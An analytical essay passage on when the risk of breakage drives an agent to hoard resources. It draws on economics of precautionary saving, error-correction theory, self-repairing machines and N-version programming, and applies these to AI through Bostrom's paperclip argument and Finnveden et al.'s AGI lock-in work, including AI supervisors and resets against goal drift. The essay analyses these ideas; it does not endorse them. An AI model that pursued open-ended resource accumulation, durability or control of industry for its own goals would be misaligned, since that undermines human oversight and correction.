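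This assumes that the spares in the store are safe from the heat. If the machines instead fail together because of a defect that disables all of them about once in 190 years, and the spares have the same defect, no number of spares can make the agent 99.9 percent sure of having enough. Correlated failure therefore raises the demand for spares only if the spares can survive whatever disables the machines.

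### Saving for a bad year

An agent can also prepare for breakage by using less now and saving the rest. Suppose an agent gets 100 units this year from machines it can't replace, and will get either 150 or 50 next year, with equal probability. Whatever it saves stays intact. If it cared equally about both years and were certain to get 100 next year, it would have no reason to save. With the uncertain income, an agent with logarithmic utility saves about 11 units, and the cautious agent, whose utility is −1/w, saves about 15.

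Saving more in response to risk requires a condition beyond risk aversion, which Leland (1968) identified in *Saving and Uncertainty* and Miles Kimball later named prudence. A prudent agent's utility function has a positive third derivative, which means the value of an extra unit falls more and more slowly as the agent gets richer. Losing 50 units therefore raises that value by more than gaining 50 lowers it. A wider spread in next year's income then makes an extra unit more valuable on average, so the agent saves more. If utility is quadratic, the third derivative is zero and the agent saves nothing here, although it is risk-averse.

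Breakage usually lowers average income as well as widening the spread, so the condition for saving more is weaker. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2008) prove in *Changes in Risk and the Demand for Saving* that if future income gets worse, meaning that low outcomes become more likely, every risk-averse agent saves more, prudent or not. Ventura and Horioka (2025) make the same point in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?* about risks that can only cause a loss, and add that prudence affects how much the agent saves. Suppose next year's income is 100 units, with a 5 percent chance that a breakdown cuts it to 50. The agent with quadratic utility saves 1.25 units and the cautious agent saves about 3.2.

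Insurance can remove the need for larger savings. In one of Ventura and Horioka's examples, a logarithmic agent has 10 units now and will have either 2 or 6 later, with equal probability. It saves about 3.3 units if saving is its only protection. If it can buy insurance at a fair price, it spends 2 units on insurance and saves 1. The total of 3 is the same amount it would have saved with a guaranteed later income of 4. But somebody else has to bear the risk, and an agent that controlled most of the world's resources would have trouble finding an insurer.

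People do seem to save for this reason, although economists disagree about how much. Ventura and Horioka cite an estimate that extra uncertainty about income accounted for 32 to 50 percent of wealth in a sample of American households. The motive doesn't imply endless accumulation. *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997) describes consumers who face substantial income risk but are impatient. On average, their spending grows as fast as their income, so they keep a reserve without saving an ever larger share of what they earn.

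### A limited goal and unlimited resources

An agent with a limited goal can still want more resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent keeps checking as long as it has nothing better to do with the resources. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applies the argument to an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never completely rule out that it hallucinated making them or that its memories are false, so continuing always has a slightly higher expected utility than stopping.

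Faulty memory is a kind of breakage, so this is an argument that breakage can make demand for resources unlimited. The argument's strength depends on how quickly additional resources reduce the remaining chance of failure, and on what they cost.

In the earlier example, an agent needs just one working machine, and each machine has an independent 5 percent chance of failing. Each extra machine raises the agent's chance of success, but by only a twentieth as much as the one before. If machines are free, the agent always wants another. If each costs a millionth of what success is worth, it stops at five. Cutting the cost to a billionth raises that only to seven, so even a tiny cost keeps the number of machines it wants small.

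An agent's doubts may shrink more slowly if each new test shares some of the faults of the old ones. Suppose the chance of failure with n units of equipment is 1/n. The agent then stops adding units at 1,000 if each costs a millionth of what success is worth, and at about 32,000 if each costs a billionth. If a single undetectable fault could mislead every test, more tests of the same kind would eventually stop reducing the chance of failure. The agent might then look for a completely different way of checking, which could take far more resources than repeating the old tests.

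Bostrom's argument assumes that continuing has no relevant downside for the agent. This can be false even when resources are free, because holding them can be dangerous. Suppose again that independent machines reduce the chance of failure, and that each one has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a fire that destroys the finished paperclips. The fire risk alone would stop the agent at seven machines, even if machines were free. It could avoid this limit by putting new machines far from the paperclips, as long as the damage couldn't reach the paperclips some other way.

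Another reply is to build an agent that satisfices, which means it accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Breakage makes this agent want more too, but it has no reason to add resources once its plan is good enough. If it has to be 95 percent sure of keeping 100 machines running, it needs 9 spares at a 5 percent failure rate and 27 at a 20 percent rate.

A satisficing agent that only needs to be 95 percent sure of success has no reason to avoid using more resources than it needs. A plan that uses a whole planet to become 99.9999 percent sure also meets the standard, so what the agent does depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. The standard may also be impossible to reach with ordinary spares. If a shared defect has a 10 percent chance of stopping all the machines and spares, adding more spares can't make the agent more than 90 percent sure, and it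 might resort to something more drastic. Satisficing seems to me a good safeguard only if the agent also prefers plans that use fewer resources.

### Making losses smaller or rarer

Spares reduce the harm from a breakdown without making breakdowns less likely. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called this kind of spending "self-insurance" and used "self-protection" for spending that makes a loss less likely. A wall that stops a fire from spreading is self-insurance, while safer wiring that prevents fires is self-protection. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definitions.

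A more risk-averse agent spends more on self-insurance, but Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that it may spend less on self-protection. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter 2024) illustrates this with someone who has 200 units and a 65 percent chance of losing 100. Spending 30 units would lower that chance to 35 percent. The average outcome is 135 units either way, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. The variance is also the same.

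A prudent agent declines the protection. The 30 units are gone whether or not the loss happens, so the worst outcome falls from 100 units to 70. If the same agent could instead pay to make the loss smaller, its worst outcome would improve as long as the price was less than the reduction in the loss. These are the most that the risk-neutral agent and the cautious agent would pay in variations on Peter's example:

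| What the payment does | Risk-neutral agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of losing 100 from 65 to 35 percent | 30 | 23 |
| Cuts the chance of losing 100 from 5 to 1 percent | 4 | 7.5 |
| Cuts the loss from 100 to 70, with a 65 percent chance of loss | 19.5 | 26 |

The cautious agent spends less on protection than the risk-neutral agent only when the loss is likely. Peter describes a 1999 result that generalizes this by showing that greater risk aversion raises spending on self-protection if the probability of loss is low enough. The threshold depends on both agents being compared, which makes it hard to work out in practice. Peter also reports that no agent is more careful than another in every situation, because for any two agents that maximize expected utility, each would spend more than the other on some form of protection.

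Self-protection can reduce the holdings an agent wants. If maintenance halves the failure rate to 2.5 percent, an agent with 10,000 machines that fail independently needs about 290 spares instead of 550. So a cautious agent may spend heavily on prevention and need fewer spares when breakdowns are rare, but prefer to stockpile when they are common.

### When breakage enlarges holdings and when it shrinks them

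So far, the agent's savings and spares have mostly been safe. If they can break too, the agent has one reason to save more and one to save less. It will have less next year, which makes each surviving unit more valuable, but each unit it saves now does less good because it may break.

Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide between this year and next, and cares equally about both. If nothing breaks, each of these agents saves 50. The table gives what they save if three-quarters of their savings are certain to break, and what they save if each unit saved is equally likely to become 1.5 units or 0.5, with all the units sharing the same luck:

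| Agent | Utility | Three-quarters breaks | 1.5 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly risk-averse | √w | 20 | 48 |
| Logarithmic | log w | 50 | 50 |
| Cautious | −1/w | 67 | 54 |

Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger prove that if an agent's relative risk aversion is always above 1, it saves more when low returns on its savings become more likely. For agents with constant relative risk aversion, the same threshold applies when returns become more spread out around the same average. The logarithmic agent, with a relative risk aversion of 1, is exactly at the threshold.

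An agent with constant absolute risk aversion can respond to worse returns by saving less when it is small and saving more once it has grown. If its coefficient a is 0.02, the switch happens when it expects to have 50 units to use next year.

These models use one number for both dislike of risk and dislike of having much more to use in one year than in another. Selden and Wei (2024), in *Precautionary Saving and Capital Risk*, separate the two in a model where an agent can hold both a safe asset and a risky one. When the risky asset gets riskier, total saving rises only if the agent is reluctant enough to shift its use of resources between years. So an agent could be extremely averse to risk and still respond to breakage by using its resources sooner. Because buying more of a risky asset can add to the agent's risk, Selden and Wei count only extra saving in the safe asset as precautionary.

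An agent may also try to hold more and still end up with less. When three-quarters of its savings break, the cautious agent saves 67 units instead of 50 but has only about 17 left the following year. The 67 units are the relevant figure for concerns about how much an agent takes from its surroundings, and the 17 for concerns about how much it can do next year.

An agent that needs a fixed number of working machines wants to hold more as the failure rate rises, until the job is no longer worthwhile. To be 99 percent sure of having 100 working machines at the end of the year without replacing any, it must start with about 111 at a 5 percent failure rate, 138 at 20 percent and 235 at 50 percent. If the job is worth only as much as 200 machines, the agent gives up before the failure rate reaches 50 percent and holds none.

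Breakage therefore tends to make an agent want more resources when it can't easily do with less and extra units are likely to survive whatever breaks the others. It tends to make the agent want fewer when it can use its resources now instead of holding them, when preventing breakage takes fewer resources than keeping spares, or when extra units endanger what it already has.

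## Redundancy, error correction and self-repair

An agent that fixes failures as they happen needs far fewer spares than one that must wait until the end of the year. The best argument that a capable agent can ignore breakage is that the chance of failure can fall exponentially as the agent adds redundancy. Even enormous holdings would then need relatively little redundancy to protect them. Mathematicians have proved much of this for information.

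### Voting among copies

Suppose an agent stores a bit, a single 0 or 1, in three places and goes by whichever value at least two of them show. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a wrong majority = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 0.01, this is about 0.0003. With five copies the chance is about 0.00001, and with seven about 0.0000003. Each extra pair of copies makes the chance 25 to 30 times smaller.

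A much bigger job needs only a few more copies of each step. Suppose a calculation has a million steps, a processor gets each step wrong 1 percent of the time, and the agent wants less than a 1 percent chance of any error after voting. Running every step 11 times is enough, and for a trillion steps the number rises only to 19. The number of copies grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, w, so the total work grows as w log w.

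Voting helps only if each copy is right more often than not. If each copy has a 0.6 probability of error, a majority vote of three raises it to 0.65. This condition applies to each question separately, so a good average isn't enough. Suppose AI models get 1 percent of easy questions wrong and 60 percent of hard ones, and a tenth of all questions are hard. A single model is wrong about 7 percent of the time. A very large committee gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so its error rate is about 10 percent.

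Splitting a task into very small steps can avoid this problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The 20-disk version takes just over a million moves, and a single wrong move ruins the solution. For each move, they gave a fresh copy of the model the current position and the strategy to follow. They then asked more copies the same question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

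If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one tempting wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 0.999 and k at 3, the chance of an error is about one in a billion per move, or 0.1 percent for the whole puzzle. The real run finished with no errors, although wrong answers coincided more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, since rambling is often a sign of confused reasoning. The result is impressive, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well because it has a known strategy, divides into tiny steps and has one correct answer at each step.

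### Shannon's theorem

Repeating every bit is a wasteful way to protect a long message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that much less redundancy is enough. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability p, its capacity is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

By Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, a sender can make the chance of error as small as desired while sending only slightly more than 1/(1 − H(p)) bits per message bit, if the message is long enough.

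In a long block of n bits, about pn will flip, and there are roughly 2^(nH(p)) likely patterns of flips. The receiver has to work out both the message and the pattern from the same n bits. Identifying the pattern takes about nH(p) bits, which leaves about n(1 − H(p)) bits for the message.

With a 1 percent error rate the capacity is 0.92, so sending a million-bit message reliably takes a little under 1.09 million bits. Sending everything three times would take 3 million and still leave about 300 wrong bits. The theorem doesn't give a method for building such efficient codes, but engineers have since come close to the limit. The same reasoning applies to storage, where errors build up over time instead of during transmission.

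### Computing with unreliable parts

Shannon's theorem assumes that the equipment for encoding and decoding works perfectly, but an agent whose processors can fail has no such equipment. If the agent runs several copies of a computation and takes a vote, a mistake in counting the votes makes the result wrong even if every copy agreed.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied machines in which every part can fail. One of his basic parts takes three inputs and outputs the majority, but gives the opposite answer with probability ε. If the inputs should all be the same and each is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

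ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose ε is 1 percent and the inputs are wrong 10 percent of the time. One round of voting cuts the error to 3.7 percent, a second cuts it to 1.4 percent, and further rounds bring it to about 1.03 percent, where it stays. If ε is 20 percent, the same rounds raise the error to 22 percent, then 27 percent, and eventually 50 percent, where the signal contains no information. Below the threshold of ε = 1/6, voting holds the error at a steady level however long the computation runs.

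A useful machine also has to calculate, and each calculating step adds errors. Von Neumann's first complete design tolerated failure rates of only up to 0.73 percent, and the number of parts roughly tripled with each step added to the longest chain. A chain of 160 steps would have needed about 10^76 parts, which he thought was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

His better design, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7 percent do. After each calculation, the machine shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which pushes a bundle that is mostly on or mostly off closer to fully on or fully off. Shuffling matters because errors on neighbouring wires may have the same source.

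This design works if parts fail less than about 1.07 percent of the time. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires goes wrong about 3 percent of the time. With 10,000 wires it goes wrong two or three times in 10 billion, and with 20,000, less than once in 10^18.

Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles 25 percent larger would make it about 1,600 times as reliable. He considered such large bundles impractical with the technology of 1952. Modern chips fail so rarely that they need far less redundancy.

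Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, credits von Neumann with an informal argument that about w log w unreliable parts can replace a circuit of w perfect ones, and credits Dobrushin and Ortyukov with proving it. They also found functions for which no design can do better. Pippenger showed that a constant multiple of w is enough for almost all functions. But almost all functions with many inputs are too complicated to build a circuit for, even from perfect parts.

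Later work raised the thresholds. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) report in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* that designs built from one standard two-input part work up to a failure rate of about 8.9 percent, if each part's output goes to only one other part. They show that adding a third signal value to mark detected errors raises the limit for two-input parts to 1/6.

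*Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) describes earlier findings that, in principle, a fault-tolerant design can use fewer resources overall than one without redundancy. This makes sense if unreliable parts require few enough resources.

### Correction in every part

Von Neumann's bundles need wiring between distant parts of a machine, while a cellular automaton needs only local connections. The automaton is a grid of identical cells, and each cell repeatedly updates its state based on the states of its neighbours.

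In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, the computer scientist Peter Gács points out that errors have to be corrected in every part of a machine, all the time. Running two computers and comparing them now and then isn't enough, because both will probably have gone wrong between comparisons.

Correcting errors is hardest when the cells form a single line, because at the edge of a large patch of errors the neighbouring cells don't show which side is wrong. Many researchers believed that no such line could store even one bit for ever if every cell was subject to occasional errors. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) recounts how Gács refuted this in 1986 with an "extremely intricate" construction.

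In Gács's construction, blocks of cells work together as the cells of a second, more reliable automaton, whose blocks simulate a third, and so on. An error rate of ε on one level becomes roughly ε² on the next, so one error in a thousand becomes about one in a million, then one in a trillion. The cells also store the block structure, so they have to keep repairing that too.

Only an infinite automaton can store information forever. A finite one eventually loses it, but in the known designs that work, the time this takes grows exponentially with size. A larger memory of this kind is therefore safer, which is the opposite of what Neyer expects.

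Gács's proof covers cells that update at different times, but simpler designs often need a shared clock. *Squeezing codes* (2025) introduced several simple rules for preserving a bit in a noisy grid. Chakraborty and Lee (2026) proved in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* that one of these rules works in two dimensions without a clock, even if the noise favours one value. The same rule fails in three dimensions, so they designed another that works in both two and three. Their proofs apply only when the noise is weak enough.

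Error correction also produces heat. Gács remarks that nobody could build a three-dimensional automaton of this kind to arbitrary size, because every cell gives off heat that needs a separate path out. A cube ten times as wide contains 1,000 times as many cells but has only 100 times the surface area. This limits the size of a single solid block, but an agent could avoid this limit by spreading out its equipment.

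### What repair adds

Physical equipment also lasts much longer with redundancy if the owner replaces failed parts quickly. In a mirrored pair, for example, two disks hold the same data. Suppose each disk lasts M years on average, with the same chance of failing at any age, and replacing a failed disk and copying the data onto the new one takes R years.

The first failure comes after M/2 years on average, because either disk can fail. The owner loses the data only if the other disk fails during the repair, which has a probability of about R/M. It therefore takes about M/R first failures before one of them leads to a loss, so

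average time to data loss ≈ (M/2) × (M/R) = M²/(2R)

If a disk has a 5 percent chance of failing per year, it lasts about 20 years on average. With no repairs, a pair of disks holding the same data keeps it for an average of 30 years, only 10 more than a single disk. If the owner replaces a failed disk within a day, the average rises to about 73,000 years. A third copy raises it to more than 100 million years.

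A pair keeps its data for an average of 73,000 years, though the original disks don't last that long. An owner of 73,000 pairs would still lose one pair's data in a typical year, so the expected loss stays proportional to the number of pairs, but it is a tiny fraction of the data held.

Disk arrays can survive a disk failure without keeping a second copy of all their data. In a parity scheme, one extra disk stores a summary of several others. If one of those disks fails, the owner can reconstruct its data from the summary and the surviving disks. Gibson (1991) found in *Redundant Disk Arrays* that an array with 10 percent extra capacity for parity and another 10 percent for spares can be more reliable than a mirrored array, which needs 100 percent extra.

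The formula is accurate only if disks fail independently. If some event destroys both disks once every 1,000 years, the average time to data loss falls from 73,000 years to just under 1,000. Faster repairs would barely increase that time, much as extra parts add little in the beta-factor model. Pâris and Long describe defects that affect most of the disks in a production batch, and recommend storing copies on disks from different batches and perhaps different manufacturers.

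### Keeping information for a billion years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) apply these ideas to an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that such an institution could preserve a detailed record of its goals, and pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

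The first part of their argument is that the institution could store entire AI minds, which could judge new situations in a way that written rules can't. Error correction would deal with small hardware faults. To survive earthquakes and fires, the institution would keep copies of the minds in many places and replace any it lost. It could also spread out its software and the resources needed for rebuilding. They conclude that only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the institution.

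A reader of their work asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte, about 8 × 10^15 bits, free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues link to the reply from their report. It uses an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10^−11 flips per bit per day, and assumes that the system stores several copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value once a day:

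| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | each bit has a 0.4 percent chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | about 2 million wrong bits in the petabyte |
| 5 | 99.99 percent chance that the whole petabyte is correct |

To protect against larger accidents, the estimate adds five sites, each with a 0.1 percent chance per day of losing its copy. If the institution always replaces a lost copy within a day, it has a 99.96 percent chance of never losing all five at once. The whole scheme uses 25 times the original storage. By Shannon's theorem, a better code could use much less.

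The reader then asked whether a civilisation that used 96 percent of its storage for backup would be at a disadvantage against rivals. The reply was that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would need this much protection.

The figure for the five sites depends heavily on how fast the institution replaces a lost one. If replacement took a month instead of a day, the institution would lose all five about once every three or four million years. Using ten sites instead would make a total loss very unlikely even over a billion years.

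More sites wouldn't help against a disaster that destroyed them all. Such disasters would add no more risk than the estimate already allows only if they happened less than once in about three trillion years. The calculation shows that independent accidents need not be a problem, but it doesn't establish how long the information would really last. Finnveden and colleagues treat global disasters and hostile actors separately.

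They describe their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid, but are less sure that the AI systems would stay faithful to the stored goals. They are most confident that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by letting everything stagnate. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

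### What these results assume

Error correction needs discrete states. A computer that reads a slightly weak signal as a 1 and writes a full-strength 1 removes the deviation completely. Without discrete states, small deviations build up. If each successive copy of a continuous quantity adds a random error of 0.1 percent, the typical error after 10,000 copies is about 10 percent. Finnveden and colleagues note that nearly all AI systems run on discrete numbers, and that discrete computation can approximate continuous computation as closely as desired.

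The errors also have to be independent, or nearly so. Independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults in separate places, but it fails for a meteor that hits the whole computer or a flaw that every copy shares. Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant failure probability "unrealistic", since the probability could vary with a part's inputs, history and surroundings.

Error correction works only if error rates are below a threshold, which memory chips meet easily but AI judgment does not always meet. Because models share so many errors, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends improving individual models, or grounding their answers in legal sources, over relying on consensus among them.

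Finally, repair has to be faster than decay. The billion-year estimate assumes a daily reset, a supply of electricity and new hardware whenever the old hardware starts to fail. No code can recover data from a magnetic disk that has lost its magnetism if every copy is lost too. The reply to the reader accepts this and assumes that the computers are surrounded by a working civilisation, which could itself run on error-corrected hardware.

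### Machines that repair themselves

Error correction could protect the software that runs this civilisation, but not its pumps and power stations. Gács's theorems require faults to be transient, meaning that they change a cell's state but not the rule it follows. A cell that has flipped by mistake can still correct its neighbours at the next step, but one that has burned out can't, and the other cells have no way to rebuild it.

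An agent can get closer to the digital case by building equipment from modules and replacing any module that fails a test. Data centres already do this, but it requires a supply of replacements. Suppose 1,000 parts break each year in an isolated factory that can make 99 percent of them. A store of 10,000 of the parts it can't make will last 1,000 years, and doubling the store only doubles that time. By contrast, going from three copies of each bit to five in the billion-year estimate made errors billions of times rarer. To stop depending on its store, the factory would have to make every part, including those of the machines that make parts.

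There seems to be no theorem comparable to von Neumann's for machines of this kind. Von Neumann designed a pattern that copies itself, but only within a two-dimensional cellular automaton. According to *Go Forth and Replicate*, an older article on self-copying machines, most researchers used such models because physical self-replication proved so difficult, and the models let them ignore practical matters "such as energy and physical construction". Those matters are the main difficulties for an agent that has to replace its own hardware.

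Recent theory has not filled this gap. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024) still describes robust self-replication in living systems as an unsolved problem. The 2026 proof by Chakraborty and Lee removes the need for a shared clock, but it too assumes that the cells never wear out. In the AI clusters described earlier, software can swap a broken server for a spare within minutes, but a person still has to repair or replace the broken one.

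Living things show that physical self-repair is possible. Cells build nearly all their own parts from raw materials, and life has lasted for billions of years this way. Organisms change over that time because copying errors accumulate, but an agent could avoid this by checking every new machine against an error-corrected blueprint. Nothing in principle seems to prevent an agent from combining durable digital information with this kind of self-repair.

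Another example is the human economy, which uses a great deal of human labour to replace nearly all of its worn-out machines, including those that make other machines. If AI systems and robots could do all of that labour, as Finnveden and colleagues assume, they could maintain the same industries without people. This assumption therefore resolves most of the question of physical repair, and their confidence that information would last also depends on it.

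A self-repairing economy might have to be very large. Meyerson and colleagues mention that about a billion people contribute in some way to making an iPhone, through a chain of hundreds of suppliers. Robots might manage with a much simpler system, but an agent that controlled only a few data centres would be far from having even that. It would have to rely on human suppliers for replacement parts, or gain control of enough industry to make its own.

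## What redundancy cannot remove

An agent that rebuilt its machines from an error-corrected blueprint would also reproduce any mistake in the original design, because error correction only keeps the blueprint from changing.

### Mistakes that separate designers share

One remedy is to have several designers start from scratch, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Software engineers call this N-version programming. N teams write separate programs for the same task, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

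Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

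Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 cases in a million. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on 127 cases. They actually did so on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three failed on about 40 cases in a million on average. With independent failures, the figure would have been about one in a million.

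Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lay on a line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Programs also failed together when seemingly unrelated faults affected the same inputs.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote them calling the student programmers' methods casual and arguing that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cite their own study at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA study counted faults without testing whether failures coincided. They add that a NASA-led study of 20 programs,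 which used methods close to UCLA's, also rejected independence. They seem clearly right on the statistics, but they acknowledge that nobody had run a controlled experiment on whether stricter methods reduce coincident failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. In one especially common mistake, many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle.

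Voting in groups of three cut average failures from 387 to 131 in a million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting therefore prevented most of the failures from one very bad program, but it couldn't correct a mistake that most of a group shared. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so someone who knew which programs to trust would have done better without a vote.

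The best reply to the problem of shared design faults is that an agent has to fix each one only once. Unlike worn parts, which keep failing, a corrected design stays correct, and the agent can send the correction to every copy. Knight and Leveson found and corrected 45 faults this way. Thorough testing also makes a fault much more likely to be found. A fault that appears in 419 cases out of a million has an 8 percent chance of showing up in 200 tests, but a 99 percent chance in 11,000.

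However, a test reveals a fault only if the tester knows the right answer. Knight and Leveson could check answers against their reference program. If an agent's designs and tests all contain the same misconception, more testing won't help, and the agent may discover the mistake only when something breaks.

### Goals that change through learning

An agent's goals can also change without any fault. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction can perfectly preserve a description of an AI system's goals, but that the system also has to learn facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are in a separate component, such as an explicit utility function, learning need not affect them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which experience can change. If an AI system's goals were spread out in the same way, they might change while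 all its hardware and software worked correctly. Error correction wouldn't reverse the change, because it would protect the new state.

Finnveden and colleagues' main remedy is to keep the original system and return to it. An institution facing an unfamiliar or important decision could start a fresh copy, give it the relevant information and follow its judgment. Systems that do routine work could regularly return to a well-tested state.

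Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance each month of developing different goals as it learns. Without resets, the chance of this happening within ten years is 70 percent. With monthly resets, the chance that its goals are wrong at any given moment never exceeds about 1 percent, although it could still do damage before the next reset.

Some jobs require years of accumulated knowledge, so frequent resets would make the system useless. For these, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having the system supervised by other AI systems that have less context and are tested often. The supervisors might not be able to judge every action, but they could block catastrophic ones, especially if they could read the other system's thoughts.

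They also suggest majority votes among systems with slightly different backgrounds, to remove drift that is effectively random. Like other votes, this fails if the same experience changes most of the systems in the same direction.

A fresh copy has no information about events since its creation, so it has to be briefed, and the briefing might change its values or mislead it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and having them discuss the decision. A very cautious institution could also avoid any information that seemed likely to change its systems' goals. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress.

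They think it more likely than not that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. This is plausible for an institution willing to stagnate. An agent that has to keep learning to protect its holdings has a harder choice, because learning that helps it deal with new dangers may also change what it wants.

### Machines that copy their own defects

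Machines that build other machines can pass on defects even when their instructions are perfect. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) uses this to explain why no self-copying probes from other civilisations seem to have reached our solar system. Kowald compares the probes to ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins, so inaccurate ribosomes make worse ribosomes. Biologists found that if accuracy is below a threshold, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, an outcome they called an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level.

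In Kowald's simple model, the quality of a probe after n generations is qⁿ, where q is slightly less than 1. Copying takes longer as quality falls, and stops when quality reaches 10 percent. If each generation loses 5 percent, copying stops after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100.

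Better manufacturing extends the range. If each generation loses 1 percent, the probes last 229 generations and travel more than 1,100 light years from home. At 0.1 percent, they travel about 11,500 light years. The model always ends in collapse because it assumes that every copy is worse than its parent.

Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle avoid this, as living cells do. Suppose that a machine passes on a fraction a of its own deviation from the blueprint, and that each copying adds a new deviation e. If a is less than 1, the deviation settles at

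e/(1 − a)

When machines make parts for their replacements, errors can build up over generations. If each machine passes on a times its own error, and each generation adds a new error e, then with a at 0.5 and e at 1 percent, the total error never exceeds 2 percent if the first machine is accurate. If a is 1 or more, the error keeps growing. An agent can lower a by measuring new parts against something that doesn't wear out, such as a wavelength of light, instead of against the machine that made them.

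The agent can also discard bad copies. If each probe builds two copies, and each copy has an independent 60 percent chance of being as good as its parent, the number of good probes grows by an average of 20 percent per generation. A single good probe then has a 56 percent chance of starting a line that never dies out.

Error-correcting codes solve only part of this problem. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose them as a way to stop self-copying machines from evolving. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, thinks they would also work for interstellar probes, but that a switch that cuts off supplies would not. The codes protect the instructions, but the errors Kowald describes build up "without a single bit being changed". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a similar warning that a badly made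 robot arm might build other arms with the same defect. An agent therefore has to inspect the hardware as well as the instructions.

Kowald mainly argues that nobody would want to build accurate enough probes, because inspection takes time and equipment, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer probes that copy themselves quickly, even if those probes eventually fail. This gives an agent with goals in the distant future no reason to make the same choice.

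### Systems that become harder to change

Repair restores an old design, but new circumstances may require a different one. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that large systems tend to decay as people adapt them. Changes to software, for example, create connections between parts that used to be separate, which makes later changes harder. Reorganising the program helps for a time, but eventually the owners replace it. Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems and empires, and notes that older firms grow more slowly, although they seem no more likely to die.

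In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that with enough money, the owner of a simple modular system, such as a car or a building, can replace worn parts and keep it in nearly original condition indefinitely. A firm or an organism has too many interconnected parts for this, and the connections change as it adapts.

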